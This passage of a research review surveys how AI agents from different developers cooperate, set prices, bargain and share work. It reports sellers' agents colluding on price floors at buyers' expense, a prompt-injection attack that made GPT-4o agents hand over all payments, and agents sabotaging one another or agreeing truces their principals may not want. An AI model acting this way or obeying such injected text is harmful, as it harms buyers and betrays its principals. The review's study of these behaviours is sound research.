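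The larger models followed a different trend, so a developer's small models are a poor guide to how its large ones will change. OpenAI's larger models fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The defection rate less than doubles between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50% to 94%, while cooperation falls to an eighth of its earlier level. Affonso overstates the change by warning that a company switching to the newer model would get one that defects 33 times as often. A deployer would still notice the difference, especially if its partners' agents reciprocate.

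### When different models meet

Affonso tested the 16 cheaper models in 120 different pairings. Models that usually cooperated did so less when their partner defected. Averaged over all their partners, most models cooperated with other models about as much as with copies of themselves, or less, so their self-play results give a rough upper bound on their cooperation with other models.

A tester can infer that a model that defects against its own copies probably won't cooperate with other models. But a model that always cooperates with its copies could cooperate with other models always, never, or some of the time. The bound describes an average over many partners and doesn't hold for every model.

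The ranking of models by how much they cooperate may carry over from single-model networks to mixed ones better than their exact cooperation rates. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), small open models played social dilemmas in networks whose links changed over time. Mistral always cooperated in networks of its own copies and cooperated at rates of 94 to 100% in mixed ones. Google's Gemma 3 cooperated much less in both settings, and its rate in mixed networks ranged from 44% to 81%, depending on the kind of network.

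Models that always cooperate with copies of themselves can stop cooperating when paired with a model that defects. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open models play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma in every pairing, ten times per pairing. The three large models, Meta's Llama-3-70B and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, cooperated in every round with their own copies and with one another. The fourth, Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B, defected almost every time against its copies. In every pairing that included it, both sides ended up defecting, and neither cooperated in more than about three of the 50 rounds on average.

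The small model did this just by defecting, because the best reply to a constant defector is to defect. Meta's large model cooperated perfectly with Alibaba's models and hardly at all with Meta's small one, so in this small set of models, size mattered more than developer.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos write that one such agent collapses cooperation "contagiously" in mixed populations, but they tested only pairs. In a mixed population, two large models might keep cooperating with each other while both defect against the small one. The result also depends on whether the models reason before answering. In these games, the models gave only the name of an action. When they reasoned step by step first, the large models mostly defected even against copies of themselves, although the two Qwen models varied between runs.

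Cooperation is even harder to get when agents meet only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six recent models in every possible match-up across four social dilemmas. All six defected throughout when they played each game once. Repeating the game helped, but cooperation dropped sharply when partners varied. The two most effective rule changes were letting agents sign contracts to pay each other depending on what they did, and letting them hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public. A cooperation rate from ten rounds with the same partner is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a one-off purchase from a stranger.

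### A group that one agent can sink

The newest cross-play experiment shows how two models with similar average behaviour can fail together. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested one inexpensive model from each of five developers in a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses what they have left with probability *p*.

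A player who contributes an equal share of the target gives 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average, so reaching the target is better for the group only when *p* is above one half. In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed nearly the same amount at every positive risk, whether or not the target was worth reaching.

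| Model | Self-play groups that reached the target | Expected units kept per player | Main reason for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | Paid when the risk was too low to justify it |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | Kept paying after the target was met |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | Paid when the risk was too low to justify it |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | Paid when the risk was too low to justify it |
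| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | Stopped paying in the last round |

The best possible average was 25.5. Gemini's and Grok's groups had identical success rates, but Grok's groups kept a quarter as much as Gemini's. The four models other than Luna contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing benefited no one.

Huynh and colleagues then mixed two models at a time in 1,500 games. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games (37%). All-Gemini groups always succeeded and all-Qwen groups almost never did, so the average of their success rates, weighted by each model's share of the mixed group, would be about 84%. The composition effect, which is the difference between the actual rate and this average, was roughly −47 percentage points.

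Qwen and Gemini agents contributed almost the same amount in the first nine rounds. Gemini agents contribute exactly 2 units per round, so their group reaches 120 only if everyone contributes until the end. When the pool was one round of equal shares short of 120 going into the last round, Qwen agents contributed nothing in 92% of cases, and Gemini agents did so in 0.1%. Measuring only average contributions would have shown little difference between the two models.

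Grok had the opposite effect. Its overpayment wasted most of the money in all-Grok groups, but one Grok agent was enough to help five Qwen agents succeed in most games. The other models benefited at Grok's expense. For example, a Luna agent grouped with five Grok agents contributed only 10.5 units, about half an equal share. Groups of Claude Haiku agents also paid enough extra to cover a Qwen agent's missing payment.

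These results come from one game with ten trials per condition. The agents had to add up the pool themselves, so some of the wasted payments may have been arithmetic errors. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases in the prompt that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution in self-play rose from 18.4 units to 34.7, and its groups began reaching the target. They used only the original wording in the mixed games, so the Gemini and Qwen groups might not fail under another prompt.

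### What might cause the differences

Training data, fine-tuning, model size and the prompt could all affect how a model cooperates, and there is some evidence for each.

A tendency to cooperate may come partly from a model's pretraining text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured which action Llama-3-8B's internal activity favoured after each of its 32 layers. The probability of cooperating rose to 0.95 late in the network, and the final layer cut it to 0.39. By changing one component of that activity, they could move the probability from zero to more than 0.9. The late rise also appeared in the version of the model that hadn't been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this fine-tuning didn't create it.

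They also claim that the size of the final cut matches how three models behave when reasoning step by step, but this is inconsistent with their own results. Llama-3-70B ended with the highest probability of cooperating, 0.82, yet it almost always defected when it reasoned step by step.

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles, while other developers rely more on people's ratings of answers. Affonso suspects that this difference in fine-tuning makes Anthropic's models more consistent, but accepts that the data can't establish the cause.

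Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens tested 41 open models in six games for *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). Larger models played somewhat closer to what was best for the group, but model families still differed after the researchers controlled for size.

The prompt can matter more than any of these. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept the structure of the prisoner's dilemma but first removed the game's name and then also renamed the actions Circle and Square. The percentages show how often each model cooperated with copies of itself.

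| Model | Named game | Neutral task, actions still called Cooperate and Defect | Neutral task, actions called Circle and Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 47% |

When the games were reworded, the small model that had ruined cooperation in every pairing became the most cooperative of the four. Results in the reworded games varied a lot across a handful of runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the large models' perfect cooperation clearly depended on the wording. Affonso's study avoids this particular effect by using neutral letters. Affonso also planned to vary the framing but didn't do so at scale.

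Instructions about goals have a similar effect. In the shared-risk game, Huynh and colleagues added an opening that told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku's average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4, but Grok's barely changed. An instruction such as "get me the best deal" may therefore affect one developer's agent much more than another's.

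Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tried to compare developers more systematically, using four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a long prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into code. Simulated populations of 12 agents used these strategies, and agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, until one of the three attitudes had taken over. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each condition 500 times.

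When runs started with equal numbers of agents holding each attitude and used the standard prompt, aggression took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The two Google models therefore differed more from each other than Gemini 2.5 Flash did from the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Changing the prompt also changed Claude's results. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 12% of Claude's runs with the standard prompt and in 59% after Claude had criticised and rewritten its own strategies.

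The experiment covers models from three developers, but each model's strategies played only against strategies from the same model, so it doesn't test how models from different developers interact. Zúñiga Bolívar also assigned the attitudes, so the results measure how well a model's aggressive strategies do rather than how often it would choose to be aggressive. A model that writes poor code might also look less aggressive than it is.

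A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), removed the coding problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for every model. It compared one model from each of four Chinese developers. Aggression took over in 1% of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four of the six pairs of models differed significantly. The Chinese models averaged 5%, the same as the Western ones, so the country made less difference than the company. However, with only one model from each company, the study can't separate differences between companies from differences between individual models.

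The choice of coding model affected some results. Cooperation was the most common final state in six of 12 combinations of model and prompt when the coding model was GPT-5.4 Mini, and in nine when it was another model.

None of these studies can separate the possible causes, because developers change several of them at once. A new release may have different training data, fine-tuning and size, and developers keep most of the details private. A cleaner experiment would be to fine-tune copies of one base model in different ways, then give them all the same prompts and partners. Outsiders could do this with open models, but for most commercial models only the developer can.

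### From games to realistic work

Kumar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether behaviour in these games predicts anything useful. They scored their 41 models in the six games, then used the same models as agents in a simulated research project. Four teams of two or three agents, which shared one budget, worked one after another to analyse a dataset and write a report. Across 17,388 runs, another model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

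Models' behaviour in one game was consistently related to how good their reports were. In this game, players in two groups take resources from a common pool to improve their own work, and everyone fails if either group's output is too low. After controlling for model size and standard benchmark scores, models that took one standard deviation more produced reports that scored 0.02 lower on accuracy, 0.16 lower on quality and 0.23 lower on completeness.

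The other games gave mixed results, which a single cooperativeness score would hide. Models that tried harder in a game where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Models that took more in a game about sharing a common resource wrote less accurate reports, but these scored higher for quality.

The correlations also don't show that making a model more cooperative in games would improve its work. Kumar and colleagues tested something similar by prompting agents to think about what the other agents knew and wanted. The prompts moved agents towards the best result for the group in the games, but in the research project they improved completeness slightly and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

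A model's answers about its choices don't reliably show how it will play. When asked separately, three of the five models in the shared-risk game usually identified which of two strategies paid more at a given risk, but in the game they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. Caution could explain some of this, but not why they contributed when there was no risk.

Running all six of Kumar and colleagues' games takes about a minute and a half, while one simulated research project takes more than ten minutes, so games could be a quick way to screen models before deployment. However, because every simulated project ran on a single model, the study only supports using games to predict how a model works with its own copies. A deployer whose agents will meet other companies' agents would still have to test them together.

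## How agents bargain and set prices

Agents that set prices often settle on prices above the competitive level, even without instructions to collude. Using models from different developers for the sellers can lower prices, but not reliably. When agents haggle over a single item, the side with the stronger model tends to get a better price, and it is unclear whether the other side notices.

### Why a high price can last

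Suppose several shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. Buyers go to the cheapest shop and take 100 − *P* units in total, where *P* is the lowest price. Shops with the same price share the sales equally. If the shops set prices only once, each gains by slightly undercutting any shared price above 10, because it then takes every sale. The price falls to 10, so no shop makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

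A single owner of all the shops would choose the price that maximises joint profit, (*P* − 10)(100 − *P*). This monopoly price is 55, halfway between 10 and 100. Buyers then take 45 units, so the joint profit is 45 × 45, or 2,025. With three shops, each would earn 675.

Separate sellers can sustain that price if they meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the value a seller puts today on one unit of profit in the next round. Suppose each of *n* sellers charges 55 until somebody undercuts, then charges 10 in every later round. If nobody undercuts, each seller earns 2,025/*n* per round, worth 2,025/(*n*(1 − δ)) in total. A seller that undercuts earns almost 2,025 once and nothing afterwards. Sticking to 55 is at least as profitable as undercutting when δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

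The 2,025 cancels out of this comparison, so the same threshold applies to any shared price above 10 and up to 55. Charging 10 forever is also an equilibrium, like permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so the theory doesn't determine which price the sellers will reach.

Software sellers easily meet the threshold. A seller that discounts future profit by 5% a year and changes its price daily has a discount factor (δ) of about 0.9999, which in principle is enough to sustain a collusive price among thousands of sellers. Agreeing on that price without communicating and noticing when a seller undercuts it are harder, though public listings help with both.

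Buyers lose more than sellers gain when the price rises from 10 to 55. At 10, buyers purchase 90 units and get 4,050 in value beyond what they pay. At 55, that surplus is 1,012.5. Sellers gain 2,025 of the 3,037.5 that buyers lose, and nobody gets the rest because some sales no longer happen.

### Sellers that run on one model

Anthropic tested a similar market in August 2026. Three to eight Claude agents sold goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

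The first result is clearly collusion, but the second is ambiguous. Sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price when they compete fully, which is 10 in the example above. Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion but published neither the price levels nor the number of runs, so readers can't tell how far the agents were from competing.

An earlier experiment did measure prices against both benchmarks. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running on GPT-4, a long-outdated OpenAI model, set prices for 300 rounds. The two products differed slightly, so a seller could charge a little more than its rival and keep some customers. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The agents couldn't communicate, and they were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination.

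Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One repeated that profit was the goal, and it led to profits close to a monopolist's. Prices averaged 1.69 with the other, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without thinking about competition. Fish and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered that it would not.

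To find out what kept prices up, researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes to itself. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence the price, though each sentence accounts for only a small part of it.

The agents' behaviour doesn't fit the repeated-pricing model very well. In that model, impatient sellers can't hold a high price. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. This is a weak test, because they didn't tell the agents how impatient to be. The agents' punishments were also much milder than the permanent price war in the model. With the more collusive prompt, a ten-cent price cut by a rival was associated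 with a cut of about one cent by the agent in the next round. Conditions that would break up a human cartel may therefore have less effect on agents.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the more collusive prompt on GPT-5.2, using a high level of reasoning. Prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so better reasoning had not removed the problem. But both sellers again ran on the same model.

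### Sellers that run on different models

Mixing models could either weaken collusion or help sustain it. Sellers that can't communicate have to guess which price the others will settle on, which is easier when the others reason the same way, so mixing should weaken collusion. But one model might set a high price that the others follow.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with the cheapest current models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. In each market, four sellers with slightly different products set prices for 200 rounds. They saw the last 20 rounds of prices but couldn't send messages. Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations: four with all sellers on the same model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with each seller on a different model. The cost was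 again 1, but with four sellers the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

Lee's main measure is a profit index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Over the last 50 rounds, uniform Claude markets averaged 0.79, Gemini markets 0.72 and DeepSeek markets 0.24. GPT markets averaged −0.15 because of overpricing, not competition. The sellers' prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, which lost them too many customers.

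Markets made up only of GPT-5 Nano agents had the highest average price of all 11 combinations, although the model defected in almost every round of Affonso's cooperation games. Its play in those matrix games would have suggested low prices, since undercutting is the market equivalent of defecting.

The table compares each mixture with the average of the matching uniform markets.

| Models in the market | Profit index, mixed | Profit index, uniform average | Price, mixed | Price, uniform average |
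|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Mixing models has no consistent effect on the profit index, which rises in three mixtures and falls in four. The overall difference, 0.31 against 0.40, could easily be chance. Lee concludes that the effect depends on which models are present, and that Gemini makes markets more collusive. But the evidence for individual mixtures is mostly weak. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none of the seven effects is significant on Lee's main test. On a second test, the rise in the Gemini and Claude markets and the fall in the four-model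 market are significant.

However, the average price in all seven mixtures was lower than the average of the uniform markets, even in the two mixtures where Gemini seemed to strengthen collusion. Profits rose in those two partly because fewer markets stayed at a price that was too high even for the sellers. In four of the 20 uniform Gemini markets, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. Mixing in another model mostly prevented this, which helped the sellers and left buyers about as well off as before.

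The price differences are small where GPT is absent, between 2 and 15 cents, and Lee didn't test them for significance. The differences of 40 cents or more all involve GPT, and prices were unusually high in markets where every seller was GPT. The four-model market had the lowest price, but it also included GPT and had only one Gemini seller instead of two, so Lee's design can't show whether the price was lower because of the number of different models or because of one of these other changes.

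Lee traces much of the pattern to opening prices. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped, so prices stayed near whatever level they had reached. After that point, when a rival had just undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%.

An agent built to exploit such partners could earn much more. If three sellers hold the monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit per round rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each of the others' profits falls to 0.08. None of the four models fully exploited this, though DeepSeek came closest. The high prices in these markets may therefore depend on nobody having trained an agent to look for such opportunities.

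Sellers that set high prices earned less than sellers that followed with slightly lower ones. When two sellers ran on Gemini and two on DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the four-model market, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different prompts, the seller with the lower price also earned more.

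One model, GPT-5 Nano, was also enough to keep prices from stabilizing in most markets. Prices became stable in 102 of 120 markets without it and in 11 of 100 markets with it. The GPT agents kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals treated each move as a signal and responded. This is probably specific to GPT-5 Nano with its reasoning turned down, so OpenAI's larger models may not behave the same way.

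*Institutional AI* (2026), which Lee summarises, also found that different models can collude. Pairs of sellers running on models from OpenAI, xAI and Google chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs on the same model. Telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Claude agents agreed price floors within three rounds when they had a private channel, but neither study gave sellers on different models such a channel.

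### Better for one side, for both, or for the market

When two agents haggle, as in the bicycle sale, a better price for one principal is a worse one for the other, though both can gain from the deal. Even when both principals are satisfied, the way agents choose trading partners can make the whole market work badly.

Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic's employees, mostly measured how well each principal did. Claude interviewed 69 people about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. People exchanged goods only for the deals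 in one of the all-Opus versions, and learned which one after completing a survey.

In the earlier averages, the stronger model got better prices as both buyer and seller. In one case, the same two people traded the same broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. The seller's extra $27 came from the buyer, so the stronger agent created no overall gain for the pair. Prices averaged $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, though these averages cover different items.

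Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Extra deals can benefit both sides, but some of these may have been sales that Haiku users would otherwise have made, so the experiment doesn't show that stronger agents made the market as a whole better off.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. A person with a weak agent probably couldn't have compensated by giving it tougher instructions.

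Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage, but the survey supports this only tentatively. People rated deals by Opus and Haiku agents as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was even. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That is compatible with people not noticing, but if 70% of people preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would detect that preference only about half the time. The Haiku deals were also hypothetical, so nobody had to carry them out.

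Project Deal didn't include agents from different developers. These agents might also differ in bargaining habits, such as how high their opening offers are or when they walk away.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, with an agent for each. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched the listings, asked businesses questions, received offers and paid. A meal that lacked anything the customer wanted was worth nothing to them. Otherwise it was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and the customer gained that value minus the price paid. To assess the market as a whole, the study added up these gains over all customers.

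Customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from. Microsoft's web summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, reports that GPT-5 came close to the best possible total benefit to customers when searches returned three businesses. Bansal and colleagues found that with 100 results, the total fell by 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4, but only 4% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and all these models are now out of date, so newer agents might handle long lists better.

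The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. If every customer's agent behaves this way, restaurants have more reason to reply fast than to cook well or charge less. This harm doesn't appear in any single transaction, because a customer can still get the right meal at a fair price.

Some agents were easy to cheat. In an attack called prompt injection, a restaurant hid instructions to customers' agents in its description, and agents running GPT-4o sent it all their payments. Microsoft found that Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation in the test.

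Microsoft compared markets run on different models but didn't report what happened when a stronger model bargained with a weaker one. Its customers were simulated, so no real person could notice a bad deal. The welfare measure covers only the buyers' side. If an agent talks a restaurant down by $5, measured welfare rises by $5, even though the money has only moved from the restaurant to the customer.

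In the pricing experiments, whether an outcome looks good depends on whose gain the tester counts. In Lee's Gemini and Claude markets, the sellers got 92% of the extra profit available from collusion, a good result for every seller's principal, but buyers were no better off than under a monopoly. In the four-model market, buyers kept 94% of the benefit of competition and the sellers earned almost nothing extra. A developer that scored its pricing agent only on profit would prefer the Gemini and Claude markets.

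### What competition law says about agents that match prices

US law prohibits price-fixing agreements, but a high price alone doesn't prove one. In the May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, explained that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, requires a "meeting of the minds". If each seller's agent watches public prices and independently decides to match them, buyers can pay a monopoly price even though there may be no agreement for a prosecutor to prove.

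Most of the American cases so far concern competitors that use the same pricing software. In November 2025, the Department of Justice settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may now use only rental data that is at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor oversees it. The concern was that competing landlords were pooling confidential information, not that software was setting prices. In two lawsuits over hotel pricing software, courts dismissed the claims mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves.

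By the same reasoning, two sellers don't break the law just because their agents run on the same developer's model. Glad suggested that a shared model could become the centre of a conspiracy if competitors fed it confidential data and knew that it would shape one another's prices. Sellers whose agents use models from different developers have no such centre, so a case against them would need other evidence of an agreement.

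A private channel like the one in Anthropic's experiment would provide a record of agents agreeing on price floors, but it is less clear whether their owners would be criminally liable. In Glad's view, intent "turns on what you knew and what you did with what you knew", so an owner who knowingly uses an agent to coordinate with competitors can't blame the agent. This doesn't resolve whether owners would be liable if they told their agents only to make a profit and never read the messages. Glad's speech described how prosecutors think about such questions, but it doesn't have the force of a court ruling.

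Lee's results suggest that liability could also be hard to assign. The sellers that raised prices first earned less than those that followed, so investigators would identify different firms depending on whether they looked for the one that led the increase or the one that profited most.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepts that AI systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate without any human intending it. According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), it may be able to remedy the resulting problems through a market investigation, without establishing that the businesses reached a common understanding. Such an investigation is meant to fix the market and does not punish a cartel. *AI and Consumer Markets*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig of a paper by UK regulators, includes agents aligning their behaviour with competitors' agents in its list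 of conduct under scrutiny. The European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks*.

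## How agents share work, clash and settle

Sellers' agents can settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Agents that work on the same program or server depend on one another more closely, because one agent's changes can break another's. Teams of agents do well on jobs that divide into independent parts, but often do worse than a single agent on other jobs. When agents have incompatible instructions, some sabotage one another and others agree on a truce that their principals may not want.

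### From tool to peer

The simplest way to use another agent is as a tool. One agent sends a request, the other returns an answer or a file, and the first decides what to do with it. Current agents do this well, according to Anthropic. They have more trouble with peers, which are long-running agents that have their own goals and don't take orders from one another.

Peers with different principals also have nobody with authority over all of them, as *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such agents, points out. In a team with one owner, the agents can take any disagreement to the owner for a final decision. Without a shared owner, the principals have to reach an agreement, follow a policy they agreed on beforehand, or go to an arbiter they all accept.

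Coordination gets harder the more tightly tasks depend on one another. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) classifies dependence by how far apart in time two linked actions can be. In a handover, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short window. In a simultaneous task, the agents have to choose the same target, reach it and act at the same moment. In the paper's survival game, language models did better at handovers than at simultaneous tasks.

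Two software changes can each be correct and still fail together. Suppose one programmer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants the option of sorting it in descending order, and their agents each rewrite the same line. Whichever version is kept satisfies only one programmer, although a single line could satisfy both. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of requests like this. In each pair, one program could satisfy both requests. Some pairs invited incompatible edits to the same code, and others required two separate pieces of code to fit together. The table shows how often agents on Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in the 85 pairs they attempted.

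| Arrangement | Incompatible edits | Pieces that must fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Only letting the agents know about each other and exchange messages made so little difference that it could easily be chance. Success rose sharply when each agent was also given the other's full request and told to solve both, but then either agent could do the whole job alone. Taking turns worked nearly as well and used no more computing than working at the same time, but it would be impractical with a hundred agents because each would have to wait for the other 99.

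Testing each agent's work separately would have missed many of these failures. In 58% of the cases where agents working at the same time failed because their edits were incompatible, both halves passed their own tests, but no way of combining them passed the joint tests. Sometimes the agents agreed on a correct joint design but didn't carry it out.

The same gap appeared in six set-ups with open models from three other developers, although both agents in a pair always ran on the same model. *CooperBench* (2026) also found that, for every model tested, two coding agents splitting two tasks did worse than one agent doing both, and that success fell further as more agents joined. Models that communicated more had fewer conflicts between their edits but didn't succeed more often.

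### A search that divides easily

Agents looking for security flaws depend on one another much less, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, 15 open-source projects to search and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and genuine. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Agents working separately on the same model, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21.

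The team also used far more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It used 27 million, while the separate agents used 6.5 million. The team found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents found 3.2, so adjusting for token use reduces the team's lead from nearly 13 to 1 to about 3 to 1.

The team also searched a larger area. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core directories, but roughly half of the team's findings were outside them. Counting only flaws in the core directories, the team found about 4.9 per million tokens. This slightly understates the team's rate there, because the token count still includes its searches outside the core. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable, which is reasonable because the separate agents' rate is based on only 21 findings.

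Only 12 flaws were on both lists, so the separate agents found nine that the much larger search missed. The team's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. But they could also choose where to search, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the forum from the benefit of that freedom. A better control would be 45 agents with the same freedom and token budget but no forum. The choice of model mattered too, since a team running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

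### When a team does better than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In the others, they worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, with 260 combinations in total. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

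Teams' success rates were 0.3% lower on average than the single agent's, but some teams had very large gains and others very large losses. The table gives each team's percentage change relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
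| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The agents' transcripts help explain the two extremes. A question about a company merger is easy to divide because one agent can read news about regulators, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess the effect on operations, while a coordinator combines their findings. Making a stone wall in the crafting game takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. The agents' messages to each other also used up computation they needed for reasoning.

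Whether adding agents helps seems to depend more on how well the task divides than on how often a single agent succeeds at it. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this threshold is a rough guide at best. Debating teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Coordinated teams did 19% worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded 34% of the time. The calculation behind the threshold also uses an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

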